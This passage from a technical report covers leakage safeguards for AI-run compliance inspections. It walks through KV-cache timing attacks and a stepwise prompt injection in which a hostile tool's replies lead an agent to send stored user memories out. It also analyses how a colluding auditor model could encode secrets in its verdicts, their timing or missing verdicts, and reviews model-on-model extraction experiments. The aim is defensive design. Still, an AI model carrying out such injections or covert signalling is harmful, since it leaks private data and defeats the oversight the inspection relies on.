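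Adding noise doesn't work when the secret decides whether the developer complies. Suppose the secret is whether the invented developer's largest run exceeded 10^27 FLOP, and the developer filed no notice. A truthful auditor always answers "flag" in one case and never in the other, so no finite ε can satisfy the definition of differential privacy. With ε at 1, the verifier would get the right answer no more than 73% of the time. The same problem arises if only developers with a certain training method ever break the rule, because a truthful flag then proves that the developer uses it. The two sides have to decide whether the verifier may learn such a fact, since noise can hide it only by making the verdict unreliable.

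Designers must also guess what observers might believe. Song and colleagues cite a proof that no useful output can protect a secret against every possible set of beliefs, so designers have to choose which sets to protect against. If an observer's real beliefs are within a distance *d* of the nearest chosen set, by a measure that compares probabilities, the privacy loss rises from ε to at most ε + 2*d*, so a small error does limited harm. But the beliefs of a rival with inside information may be very far from every chosen set.

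Repeated answers are an even bigger danger. *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that leaks nothing the first time it answers but can reveal everything the second time. Applied to the training method, the system would output two complete sets of records, one real and one invented, and always put the set that uses the method first. A single output wouldn't show which set was real, as long as the invented one was realistic. After two outputs, the verifier could identify the real set by looking for the one that appeared in both.

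Bai and colleagues prove that privacy losses under Pufferfish add up safely only if a system also meets conditions like those of differential privacy. They therefore recommend starting with a differentially private method and calculating how much noise the chosen secrets require. In their tests on sequences of linked records, this approach gave much more accurate answers than an earlier method. A developer who wants to use Pufferfish for weekly verdicts should insist on such a design.

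### When noise is worth adding

For a yes/no verdict about a developer, reporting less often usually works better than adding noise. A year of weekly verdicts at ε = 1 could still leak 28 bits measured by min-entropy, or about 8 bits measured by Shannon information, and an honest developer would receive 14 false flags. Truthful monthly reports over the same period, with a limit of two flags, can't leak more than 6.3 bits by either measure and add no errors. Noise is also unsuitable if a single violation would be serious, or if a false flag would start a dispute between states.

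Noise is much more useful when the verifier needs a count over many people's records. In Rinberg's example, adding separate noise to each count would stop the company from working out a new chat's topic by comparing two counts. If a customer of an AI company had 100,000 conversations, noise with a scale of 10 would give each conversation an ε of 0.1 per count. The noise would have less than a 1% chance of changing the count by more than 50, so it would hardly matter to a company looking for widespread misuse.

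## Clearing what the auditor has kept

Limiting verdicts protects the developer only if no other information about the inspected data gets out. The auditor may read thousands of records to answer one query, and copies can remain in its machines afterwards. Anyone who examines those machines, or later questions the same auditor, could learn far more than a year of verdicts would reveal. *Retained state* is any information about the inspected data that remains in the auditor or its machines after it answers.

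Information from the records can remain in the *context window*, which is the text the model is working on: the question, the records and its own reasoning. It can also remain in the *attention cache*, which stores numbers the model has calculated about that text so that it doesn't have to reread everything for each new word. Other possible places are the machines' working memory, their disks and any logs their software writes. Some AI agents also have a long-term memory, a database of notes from earlier tasks. Training on the records changes the model's weights, so information can remain there too.

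| Where data can stay | How long it lasts | How it could reach someone | How to clear it | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context window | Until the session ends | A later question in the same session | Start a new session | Read the program that assembles each session's text |
| Attention cache | Until the system restarts or needs the space | Another user times the model's responses | Restart, and never share the cache between sessions | Repeat a prompt and confirm that the answer comes no faster |
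| Working memory | Until power is off or new data replaces it | Someone reads the chips, or a later program does | Cut the power, then fill the memory with random data | Watch the power go off, and read the random data back |
| Disks | Years | Someone removes or repairs the disk | Use machines without disks, or destroy the disks | Witness the destruction |
| Long-term agent memory | Until someone deletes it | A later question retrieves it | Give the auditor none | Read the auditor's software |
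| Logs | Until an agreed date | Theft, or an appeal that opens them | Delete the file and its key | Nobody can prove that no other copy exists |
| Weights | As long as the model exists | Someone questions the model or reads its weights | Reload the agreed weights | Compare fingerprints of the weights |

### Leaks from caches and agent memory

Commercial AI services often share an attention cache, also called a KV cache, between customers. If a new prompt begins with the same words as an earlier one, the service reuses the stored numbers and answers sooner. An attacker can therefore test a guess about how another customer's prompt begins by submitting it and timing the response. Addagada's *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) reports that three attacks of this kind reconstructed other users' prompts with a 100% success rate.

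These attacks are efficient because the attacker can confirm a guess one piece at a time. Suppose a secret is 20 tokens long, the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, and the cache matches text token by token. There are 50,000^20 possible secrets, but guessing each token in turn takes at most a million attempts.

The services were vulnerable because they looked up cached text by its words alone. Addagada's remedy adds a secret value tied to each user's identity, so one user's guess never matches another user's text, but it doesn't erase anything. *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels* (2026) describes how the timing becomes unreliable for attackers when many users compete for one machine. An inspection shouldn't rely on this, since its machines may handle only one query at a time. Fixed release times hide the auditor's speed from the verifier, so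 the cache is mainly a danger if the auditor sends records to a shared model outside the sealed environment, as Rowstron's prototype did.

Agent memory has leaked in experiments too. *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) tested one agent that answered questions about medical records and another that shopped online. Each stored 200 past tasks and retrieved the three or four most similar ones as examples for each new task. The attacker, posing as an ordinary user, claimed to have lost the earlier examples and asked for them in a form the agent could produce, such as text typed into the shop's search box. Thirty prompts recovered 50 past queries from the medical agent and 26 from the shopping agent. The medical agent had picked its examples by similar spelling. When it picked them by similar meaning instead, the attack recovered only 20.

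Many services now give each user a separate memory. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Isolated but Exposed*, showed that an attacker can get around this by controlling a tool that the agent uses, such as a weather service:

1. A user's ordinary request leads the agent to call the tool.
2. The tool's reply contains an instruction to include any retrieved memories in the next call. The instruction stays in the agent's short-term memory, which lasts until the session ends.
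3. Later replies contain only a topic, such as "health". The agent retrieves memories on that topic and sends them to the tool.
4. Agents can typically make only 5 to 20 calls per request. Near the limit, the tool plants another instruction, which restarts the attack when the user returns.

In simulations with agents based on GPT-5 mini, the attack extracted 80% of the stored records when there was no limit on how often it could start, and 47% when users called the tool only 20 times.

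An auditor in a sealed environment has no outside tools, so this attack wouldn't work as it stands. But a dishonest developer could still hide an instruction in its files, and an auditor with long-term memory might save it and obey it months later. The auditor doesn't need such a memory, so the simplest defence is to leave it out.

### A fresh copy for every question

The two sides can go further and start a new copy of the auditor for each question. The copy receives only the agreed question and records, and the operators destroy it once it has answered.

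The main benefit is that a later inspection can't leak secrets from an earlier one. Suppose an auditor that secretly serves the verifier inspects the invented developer and then a second company. If it remembered the first inspection, it could encode the invented developer's secrets in its verdicts on the second company, at up to 52 bits a year under each rule. The invented developer would never see those verdicts, and its leakage budget wouldn't include them. Shumailov and colleagues add that a model without memory can't treat a user differently because of earlier dealings.

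Fresh copies don't reduce the capacity of the verdicts, though. An accomplice with no memory can still read the date in the logs and send the first bit of a secret in week one, the second in week two, and so on. Fresh copies protect a secret only if it is no longer in the records.

Using a separate copy of the auditor for each record also makes it easier to miss a violation that shows only across many records. Suppose a developer splits a run of 1.2 x 10^27 FLOP into 20 parts of 6 x 10^25, each starting from the weights that the previous part saved. If a separate copy examines each part, all 20 pass. A copy that reads all the logs can see that the parts form a single run.

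So the two sides should start a fresh copy of the auditor for each question and let it read every record the question needs. This takes more computing. If each weekly question covers the whole year so far, the auditor reads 1,378 weeks' worth of records over the year instead of 52, or 26.5 times as much.

Carrying a short note from one week to the next inside the sealed environment takes fewer resources. For example, ordinary code could record each run's computation so far and a fingerprint of its latest weights. If the auditor writes any part of the note, the two sides should limit that part as they would an output, because it could carry secrets into the next inspection. Past verdicts and budget totals are safe to keep, since both sides already know them.

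### Weights that carry records out

An auditor might improve by training on past inspections, but its weights could carry those records wherever the model went next. Hospitals and statistical agencies face a similar problem. *Machine learning models in trusted research environments* (Ritchie, Tilbrook and colleagues, 2023) examines secure facilities where researchers analyse confidential data and staff check every result before it leaves. The staff know how to check a table or a simple statistical model, but a machine learning model may have millions of parameters in a file that nobody can read by eye.

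Records can get into such a file by accident, because some models, such as support vector machines, routinely store part of their training data. A researcher could also hide records among the parameters. Ritchie and colleagues found no clear procedure for detecting this. They also point out that an inexact copy can still do harm, since people can recognise a face from a poor reconstruction.

That work covered models trained on structured data and left out large language models, but larger models have more room for hidden information. If training changed just 10 million of an auditor's 16-bit parameters, those parameters could hold 160 million bits. Language models can also retain traces that nobody put there deliberately, and the membership attacks described earlier exploit them.

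*Machine unlearning* is meant to remove the influence of chosen data from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. It would be a poor way to clear an auditor, because a different prompt or further training might bring back a record that the model no longer repeats in response to the tested prompts.

An inspection can avoid the problem because both sides agreed on the auditor's weights before it saw any records. They can keep those weights on a read-only device, reload them for each question and compare fingerprints afterwards, since changing even one parameter would change the fingerprint. If the auditor needs to improve, its makers can train it on made-up records outside the sealed environment, and the new version would need approval like any other.

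### Emptying the machines

Reloading the weights leaves other data in the machines. Cutting the power clears ordinary working memory, usually within seconds or minutes, and witnesses from both sides can watch the power being cut. An attacker who reaches the chips quickly can chill them so that the data fades more slowly, then read what remains. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) lists this *cold boot attack* among the physical risks to shielded hardware. To prevent it, guards should keep everyone away from the machines for a while after the power goes off.

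In January 2025, Shumailov and colleagues wrote that the shielded modes of two widely used AI chips, Nvidia's H100 and H200, had no mechanism to ensure that nothing from one computation remained for the next. Operators had to isolate the chips and switch them off and on again, which was expensive. Newer chips or software may have changed this. The fast shielded systems of 2026 show that data can be shielded during a computation without slowing it much, but they don't show that the data is erased afterwards. The two sides should therefore test the erasure on the exact chips they plan to use.

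Cankaya describes a wipe that doesn't depend on the chip maker's word. It is meant for a developer's AI servers but would suit the auditor's machines too:

1. The two sides establish how much memory and storage the machine has.
2. They fill all of it with random data, which the machine can't compress to make room for anything else.
3. The checker asks for the contents of randomly chosen locations and times the replies.

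The reply time shows whether the random data is in working memory rather than on disk. Working memory responds in about 100 billionths of a second, while even the fastest disks take several millionths. A reply could also come from the memory of a neighbouring server, and Cankaya knows of no demonstration that timing can rule this out, so unplugging the network during the wipe is safer.

Cankaya estimates that wiping the volatile memory of a *pod*, a group of up to a few hundred AI chips, would take tens of minutes, and wiping its disks would take hours. The estimates come from a working draft, and experiments with the method are at an early stage. Either delay would be tolerable for a weekly inspection on a few racks.

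As with sampled records, 300 random samples would probably expose a machine that held back 1% of its memory. But a 256-bit key is only 32 bytes, so in a machine with a terabyte of memory, 300 one-byte samples would have about one chance in 100 million of hitting it. To protect small secrets, the checker has to read back the whole memory, for instance by having the machine calculate a fingerprint of it in an order chosen at the last moment.

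Disks are harder to clear. Solid-state disks have spare capacity that ordinary commands can't reach, and Cankaya does not settle what a cheat could hide there. An auditor that runs entirely in working memory avoids the problem. If it needs disks, it can encrypt everything it writes with a key that exists only in working memory and is lost when the power goes off. The operators can then destroy the disks when they retire the machines.

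Both sides also need to know that the software makes no extra copies. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend letting the data owner trace the data's path through the system and confirm that nothing saves, copies or logs it. Reading the source code isn't enough, because the running program might differ from it. Each side should be able to build the program from the code and compare the result with what is running. A retired version with a known flaw is also a risk if it can still obtain decryption keys, because an attacker can restart it and use the flaw to get at the data.

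Keeping the machines in the developer's building makes any leftover records less dangerous, since they stay with the developer, who owns them. But the verifier's secrets, such as sealed questions, stay there too, so both sides have a reason to want a full wipe before anyone removes, repairs or opens a machine.

### NDAI agreements

Stephenson and colleagues propose a use of sealed environments that depends even more on deletion. To let an inventor show a buyer an idea without giving it away, they suggest an *NDAI agreement* (the name combines AI with NDA, a nondisclosure agreement), in which an AI agent looks at the idea on the buyer's behalf:

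1. The inventor and the buyer each send an agent into a sealed environment, and the buyer gives its agent a maximum budget.
2. The inventor's agent reveals the idea, and the two agents negotiate a price.
3. If both accept, the environment releases the idea to the buyer and the payment to the inventor.
4. If either agent exits, or an agreed time runs out, the environment deletes the whole session.

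The paper presents a theoretical model and assumes that the sealed hardware works, although it acknowledges that side channels could defeat the hardware. As a partial safeguard, the paper suggests splitting the secret among environments from several providers, so that an attacker would have to break into more than one.

Deleting what an agent has learned doesn't hide the outcome. A buyer whose agent walks away knows that no acceptable deal was possible within its budget. By sending the agent back with a slightly higher budget each time, the buyer can work out roughly what the inventor would accept. The paper acknowledges that a single fact can be valuable, and says that news of a controlled nuclear chain reaction during the Second World War would have been enough to steer rival programmes away from dead ends.

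Deleting everything works well after a failed sale because the two sides have little to argue about, but after an inspection, one side may dispute the verdict.

### Who keeps the logs

An appeal goes better if the panel can see what the auditor read and how it reached its verdict. Both sides also need logs to measure the auditor's errors and check for signs that it is working for one of them. But a leaked log of the auditor's reasoning may do more harm than a leak of the records themselves, because it contains the few important lines among millions, with explanations. It also shows how the auditor looks for violations, which the verifier may want to hide from the developer.

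**Encrypted logs held by the developer** keep their contents from the verifier. But if only the developer has the key, as in Rowstron's design, it can refuse to unlock them. A better arrangement would split the key into three shares, one each for the developer, the verifier and the cleared panel, and require all three to open the logs. The developer could then make every copy unreadable by destroying its share, without trusting anyone else to delete their copies. If it did so before the agreed date or refused to supply its share, it would lose the appeal.

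The encrypted file should stay on the developer's premises. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that thieves may steal encrypted model weights and wait until they can obtain the key or break the encryption. Thieves could do the same with logs.

**Hashes held by the verifier** show whether anyone has altered a log. In Cankaya's design, the developer keeps the readable evidence and the verifier holds only the hashes. The developer fails the check if it can't produce a piece of evidence that matches the stored hash.

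A fingerprint can still leak a secret that is easy to guess. If a log entry contained only the band of the invented developer's largest run, the verifier could calculate the fingerprints of all 16 possible entries and see which one matched. Adding a long random number to each entry prevents this, as long as the verifier never sees the number. But a dishonest auditor that chose the number could try about a million numbers to find one that made the last 20 bits of the fingerprint encode a message. The number should therefore come from a draw that neither side controls.

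**Fixed deletion dates** limit how long a thief has to find a log. The dates must not depend on what the logs contain, because keeping only the suspicious ones would reveal which they were. An open appeal should pause deletion, or a party could stall until the evidence was gone. Cankaya mentions an American rule that set a minimum period instead. Until the government replaced it with a risk-based policy in May 2026, the rule required federal agencies at the highest of four logging levels to keep complete recordings of their network traffic for 72 hours, which would be too short for most appeals.

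Early deletion of the underlying evidence would also rule out the later rechecks with newer software that Cankaya recommends.

The two sides can combine all three methods by handling the records and the auditor's reasoning differently. The developer keeps its own records for years, which exposes nothing new to the verifier, and the verifier keeps the fingerprints. The encrypted reasoning needs to last only until the appeals deadline. If a question comes up later, the two sides can rerun the query on the same records with a fresh copy of the same auditor. Cankaya argues that a later run can reproduce an AI computation exactly if the operators recorded the type of chip, the weights, the software versions, how the chips shared the work, and how many requests the model handled at once. They would also need to save any random numbers the auditor used to choose its words. The two sides could then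 use the fingerprint of the deleted log to check whether the second run matched the first.

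## Adding up and testing a complete inspection

The hypothetical inspection now has a safeguard for each of the six leak routes, but an auditor that secretly works for the verifier can use several routes at once, so the developer has to judge the inspection as a whole. The developer can calculate the most information a year of outputs could carry, then hire people to look for leaks the calculation doesn't cover.

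### The account for one year

Take the 52 weekly verdicts under one rule. If verdicts stop after the second flag, there are 1,379 possible histories, a capacity of 10.4 bits. Suppose the two sides also tolerate up to four missing verdicts a year before they investigate. An accomplice can then choose which weeks to block and where to place up to two flags among the rest:

| Missing verdicts | Ways to choose the missing weeks | Ways to place up to two flags in the other weeks | Histories |
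|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,379 | 1,379 |
| 1 | 52 | 1,327 | 69,004 |
| 2 | 1,326 | 1,276 | 1,691,976 |
| 3 | 22,100 | 1,226 | 27,094,600 |
| 4 | 270,725 | 1,177 | 318,643,325 |

The total is 347,500,284 histories, or 28.4 bits. This is a little too high, because it counts verdicts that go missing after the second flag, when verdicts would already have stopped. Leaving those out gives 26.9 bits, but an account like this should err on the high side.

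If the verifier can also see which minute of an agreed hour each verdict arrives in, timing adds 5.9 bits a week, or about 307 over the year, for a total of about 336. The second rule could add another 28.4 bits, but it adds no further timing information if both verdicts arrive in the same message.

The developer should start with the largest leak, which is also the cheapest to fix:

1. **Timing.** Releasing every verdict at a fixed time cuts the total from 336 bits to 28.4, and the verifier waits a few hours longer.
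2. **Missing verdicts.** The sealed environment repeats failed comparisons out of sight. If it still has no agreed answer at the deadline, the release device sends "flag". Nothing ever goes missing, so the total falls to 10.4 bits.
3. **Frequency.** Monthly reports with the same two-flag limit bring it down to 6.3 bits, but the verifier hears of violations later.

After that, cutting capacity further doesn't help much, because the size of the invented developer's largest run and its use of the training method total only 5 bits, less than either 10.4 or 6.3. Even one verdict a year could reveal whether the developer uses the method, since that secret is only 1 bit. The developer has to protect these two secrets by controlling the questions, using auditors with different origins and having the cleared panel review each flag before the verifier sees it. The weights are safe at any of these rates,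 since leaking them would take about 3 x 10^11 years even at 52 bits a year.

These totals are upper limits, not forecasts. An honest auditor would leak far less. To leak the full 10.4 bits, an accomplice would have to use all 1,379 histories equally often, and 96% of them contain two flags. A developer that followed the rule would soon notice two false flags nearly every year, but the two small secrets need only one.

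### Telling two sets of records apart

The count covers only the outputs that somebody thought to list. A *distinguishing test* can find others. The developer prepares two sets of records that should produce the same verdict but differ in one secret. In one set, for example, the training code uses the secret method, and in the other it doesn't, while both sets keep both rules. The developer has to change every file in which the method leaves a trace. The test then runs as follows:

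1. A coin toss that the testers can't see decides which set goes into the sealed environment.
2. The auditor inspects the records exactly as it would in a real inspection.
3. The testers receive everything that leaves: the verdict, its time of arrival, the length of every message, any certificates, and readings from sensors outside the walls.
4. They guess which set went in, and the developer records whether they were right.
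5. The operators wipe the machines and start again with a fresh copy of the auditor.

Testers who learn nothing will be right about half the time. The correct verdict must be the same for both sets, or the testers could tell them apart just by reading it. To test whether the inspection leaks the size of the largest run, the developer could compare bands 3 and 7, which are both below 10^27 FLOP, but not bands 7 and 12.

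A *planted secret*, or canary, is a made-up fact that the developer inserts so that everyone can later check whether it leaked. Choi, Cao and colleagues (2025) used canaries in *ContextLeak* to test systems in which a language model reads private examples before answering a question. Half the time, they inserted a canary, such as a random string, a rare word or a false statement like "The sun rises from the west", and then tried to tell from the output whether it was there. The test works even if the model can only choose from fixed labels, because the tester can ask for one label if the canary is present and another if it isn't. Their attacks consistently got past defences that relied on telling the model to keep its examples private.

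Choi and colleagues chose unusual records to plant because ordinary ones show only average leakage. To find the worst leaks, testers also need as much freedom as the verifier would have, including the freedom to choose their questions if the verifier may do so.

Checking every secret against every other would take too long, but *Bayes Security* (2020) describes a shortcut. If nobody can tell either of two secrets from a third more than 55% of the time, nobody can tell the two apart more than 60% of the time. The eight bands below 10^27 FLOP form 28 pairs, but comparing seven of the bands with the eighth gives a limit for all 28 pairs.

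### How many trials are enough

Suppose the developer claims that nobody can tell the two sets apart more than 55% of the time, which means a leakage of at most log2(0.55 / 0.5), or 0.14 bits. The testers run 290 trials and guess right in 145. If their true success rate were 55%, they would get 145 or fewer right less than 5% of the time, so the result supports the claim with 95% confidence. This is the *Clopper–Pearson* method, the usual way to turn a count of successes into a limit on the true rate.

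Testers who learn nothing will still score above half in about half of all tests, by luck. A developer that wants an 80% chance of passing should therefore plan for about 620 trials. Supporting a limit of 51% would take about 6,900 trials, even if the testers scored exactly half.

Each trial should also cover a whole simulated year. A tester who guesses right 55% of the time after one verdict could be right about 76% of the time after a year, by taking the majority of 52 independent weekly guesses. But 290 simulated years contain 15,080 weekly inspections, so the test may take far more resources than the inspection. The trials must also be independent of each other. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) proves that repeated guessing gives a valid limit under that condition.

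Overall accuracy can hide a serious leak, as it did with the one-query attack on image classifiers. In *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022), Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues tested a published program for training models privately, with a claimed ε of 0.21. They trained 100,000 models on a collection of handwritten digits and another 100,000 on the same collection plus one mislabelled image. They guessed "present" whenever a model fitted that image unusually well, which happened for 4,922 of the models trained with the image and only 174 of those trained without it. Their guesses were right just 52% of the time across both groups, but a guess of "present" was very strong evidence that the model had been trained on the image.

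The calculation that exposes this kind of leak compares the two rates:

ε ≥ ln( (rate of correct "present" guesses − δ) / rate of false "present" guesses ).

After allowing for chance, Tramèr and colleagues found that ε was above 2.79, more than ten times the claimed value. A coding mistake had made the program add far too little noise. They calculated that 1,000 models would have been enough to disprove the claim with 99% confidence.

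Two of their precautions would suit an inspection. They discarded every model they had used to choose the image and the cut-off for guessing "present", then trained new ones for the real test, because an attack looks too good on the trials used to tune it. They also pointed out that a failed attack would not have confirmed the program's privacy, since the guarantee covers every possible record and they had tried only one. Testing several secrets requires another precaution, because a false result is likely in 20 tests at the 5% level. *Canaries in the Bank* (2026) keeps the overall chance of error at 5% across four limits for each of five planted records.

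So the 290 poor guesses only put an upper bound on what these testers can learn from these records, and a better tester might still succeed. More trials can't remove this uncertainty completely. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (2018) proves that no finite number of samples is enough to estimate one standard worst-case measure of leakage, unless the analyst knows how rare the rarest secret can be. A secret too rare to appear in the test might produce an output that no other secret produces, and that output would reveal it.

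The developer can at least check whether its testers are competent by secretly including an auditor that leaks on purpose, perhaps by answering slightly later when the records contain the training method. If the delay lets a good tester guess correctly 60% of the time whether the method is there, 290 trials have about a 96% chance of revealing the leak. If the testers miss it, their failure to find leaks in other auditors is only weak evidence that those auditors don't leak.

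### When one model questions another

The best evidence on how AI models leak under questioning comes from assistants that hold personal data. *Disclosure Audits for LLM Agents* (Das, Sandler and Fioretto, 2025) tested whether one model could extract a secret from another. The target was given a person's records, a task such as verifying an insurance claim, and a list of facts it must not disclose. The attacker was given the task but not the records. For up to 100 exchanges, it revised its plan after each reply and wrote a new question that sounded relevant to the task. A separate model, which was given the secret, judged whether the target had revealed it.

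| Secret | Success of the two new attackers | Success of two earlier attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Family medical history | 65% and 75% | 15% and 55% |
| Confidential meetings | 35% and 45% | 0% |
| Other job interviews | 55% | 0% |

A target that resisted the earlier attacks completely could still fail against an attacker that adapted. When Das and colleagues varied the size of the model behind the attacker with the 65% success rate, its success rate rose from 55% with 8 billion parameters to 90% with 70 billion.

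They also counted secrets that the target never stated. In one conversation, the target mentioned a prescription for sertraline, an antidepressant, and the attacker correctly inferred depression. The attacker guessed each patient's mental health condition 20 times from altered versions of the conversation, and a leak counted if at least 90% of the guesses named the correct condition. This happened for 70% of patients in one version of the experiment and 60% in the other. But the attacker wrongly diagnosed every patient who had no condition, so a real attacker couldn't have trusted all its confident guesses.

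Each result covers only 20 people, so 15 successes are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 51% to 91% (Clopper–Pearson method). The target was also a single model with 32 billion parameters, so the exact percentages matter less than the attackers' clear advantage over fixed questions.

Models can leak secrets in conversation even without an attacker. In *Loose Lips*, Sharma, Hussain and colleagues (2026) had pairs of models cooperate on everyday tasks and found that leakage rose as much as threefold when conversations grew from one turn to six. The models that shared more of what a task required also disclosed more of what they should have withheld.

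These rates apply to an auditor that writes reports or discusses its findings with the verifier. They don't carry over to the invented inspection, where the auditor answers only "pass" or "flag" and so can't mention sertraline. The rates also suggest that testers should use an attacking model that adapts, though a more capable attacker may not be enough by itself. *Searching for Privacy Risks in LLM Agents via Simulation* (2025) found leaks from every model tested despite strict privacy instructions, but concluded that an effective attack also requires searching for better instructions to give the attacker.

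A reviewer may see nothing wrong with the auditor's reports even when the reports leak secrets. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) gave eight commercial models a secret number and told them to protect it. The models refused all 160 direct requests. The researchers then asked for harmless things, such as lists of random numbers, and trained a small model to work out the secret from the replies. It recovered every two-digit secret in the test from two of the models, and 82% of four-digit secrets from Claude Opus 4.6.

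Fairoze and colleagues think the models leaked the secret number by avoiding it. Stronger instructions to keep the secret made Opus leak more. Two of the eight models leaked nothing detectable about secrets of four digits or more, and ordinary prose leaked almost nothing about the numbers. In a separate experiment, though, routine messages carried traces of personal facts they never mentioned. At the same low rate of false alarms, a trained model detected 14% of the facts present and a model that only read the text detected 8%. That experiment covered one invented person, so it is weak evidence about inspection reports, but it is still a good reason to train a model on the auditor's outputs instead of relying on human readers.

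### What Attestable Audits measured

*Attestable Audits*, which proposes running an examiner's sealed test on a company's encrypted model, reports measured costs for a working prototype. The prototype ran three standard benchmarks, with 500 prompts each, on a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, compressed to fit in the shielded processor's memory.

| Machine | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | Accuracy on a general knowledge test |
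|---|---|---|---|
| Shielded processor | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% |
| Ordinary processor | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% |
| Graphics chip, uncompressed model | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% |

The paper reports the overhead of 21.7 times given earlier, but that figure matches the ordinary processor, not the shielded one. At the prices in the table, the shielded processor cost about 48 times as much as the graphics chip. Shielding only doubled the cost, and most of the rest of the increase came from not using a graphics chip.

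If the invented auditor read 300 records of 10,000 tokens each, inspecting one week's worth on the shielded processor would cost $174 and take 19 days, so the developer would need at least three machines to keep up. The newer shielded graphics chips make weekly inspections practical.

The prototype's builders argued from its design that it keeps secrets, but they didn't test this by trying to break it. Each session starts with blank memory and no disk, and only one combined result leaves. That result can be a score, which can reveal more than a pass or fail. The number of correct answers out of 500 has 501 possible values, or about 9 bits, while a pass or fail is one bit. The design assumes that nobody tries to make the service fail, so it doesn't address signals sent by blocking a result.

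### What a hostile state could add

None of these experiments involved an opponent with a state's resources. The attackers in Das and colleagues' experiments could only ask questions, not train a hidden behaviour into the target, tamper with its chips or open the machine. *Attestable Audits* depends on trust in the maker of the shielded hardware. It suggests repeating the test on several makers' hardware so that users can choose which result to believe, but then a flaw in any one maker's hardware could expose the secrets. Rowstron suggested holding every answer for a constant time, such as 20 minutes, but didn't build this into the prototype. With a 20-minute delay, an audit of about 38 questions would have lasted nearly 13 hours.

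A state with a good attack also has a strong reason to hold it back in an acceptance test. It could lose on purpose and save the attack for the real inspection. The developer should therefore choose the testers who look for leaks and pay them for each leak they find, while the verifier chooses the testers who try to obtain a false "pass". Even then, the tests may never set off a hidden trigger. Against a rival state, the counted capacity is still the limit to rely on, and a good test result is only evidence that the count left nothing out.

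### An acceptance list

A reviewer should demand the following evidence for each route and refuse the inspection if any of it is missing.

| Route of escape | Evidence to demand |
|---|---|
| Answers that accumulate | A count of every possible history for the full year under all rules, including the panel's decisions; distinguishing tests on whole simulated years |
| The auditor's choice between permitted answers | A written rule for doubtful cases; similar error rates on records with and without each important secret; a record of who trained each auditor model; proof that the testers caught the auditor built to leak |
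| Crashes, refusals and missing verdicts | Trials in which testers cause each kind of failure and observers outside see only a normal verdict at the normal time |
| Timing | Measurements outside the sealed environment showing the same release time for the shortest and longest audits, with and without reruns |
| The wording of questions | The signed list of questions, with the developer's private table of what each answer implies, alone and combined with the others |
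| Retained state | A witnessed wipe with all memory read back; matching fingerprints of the weights; a secret planted in one inspection that testers can't recover in the next |
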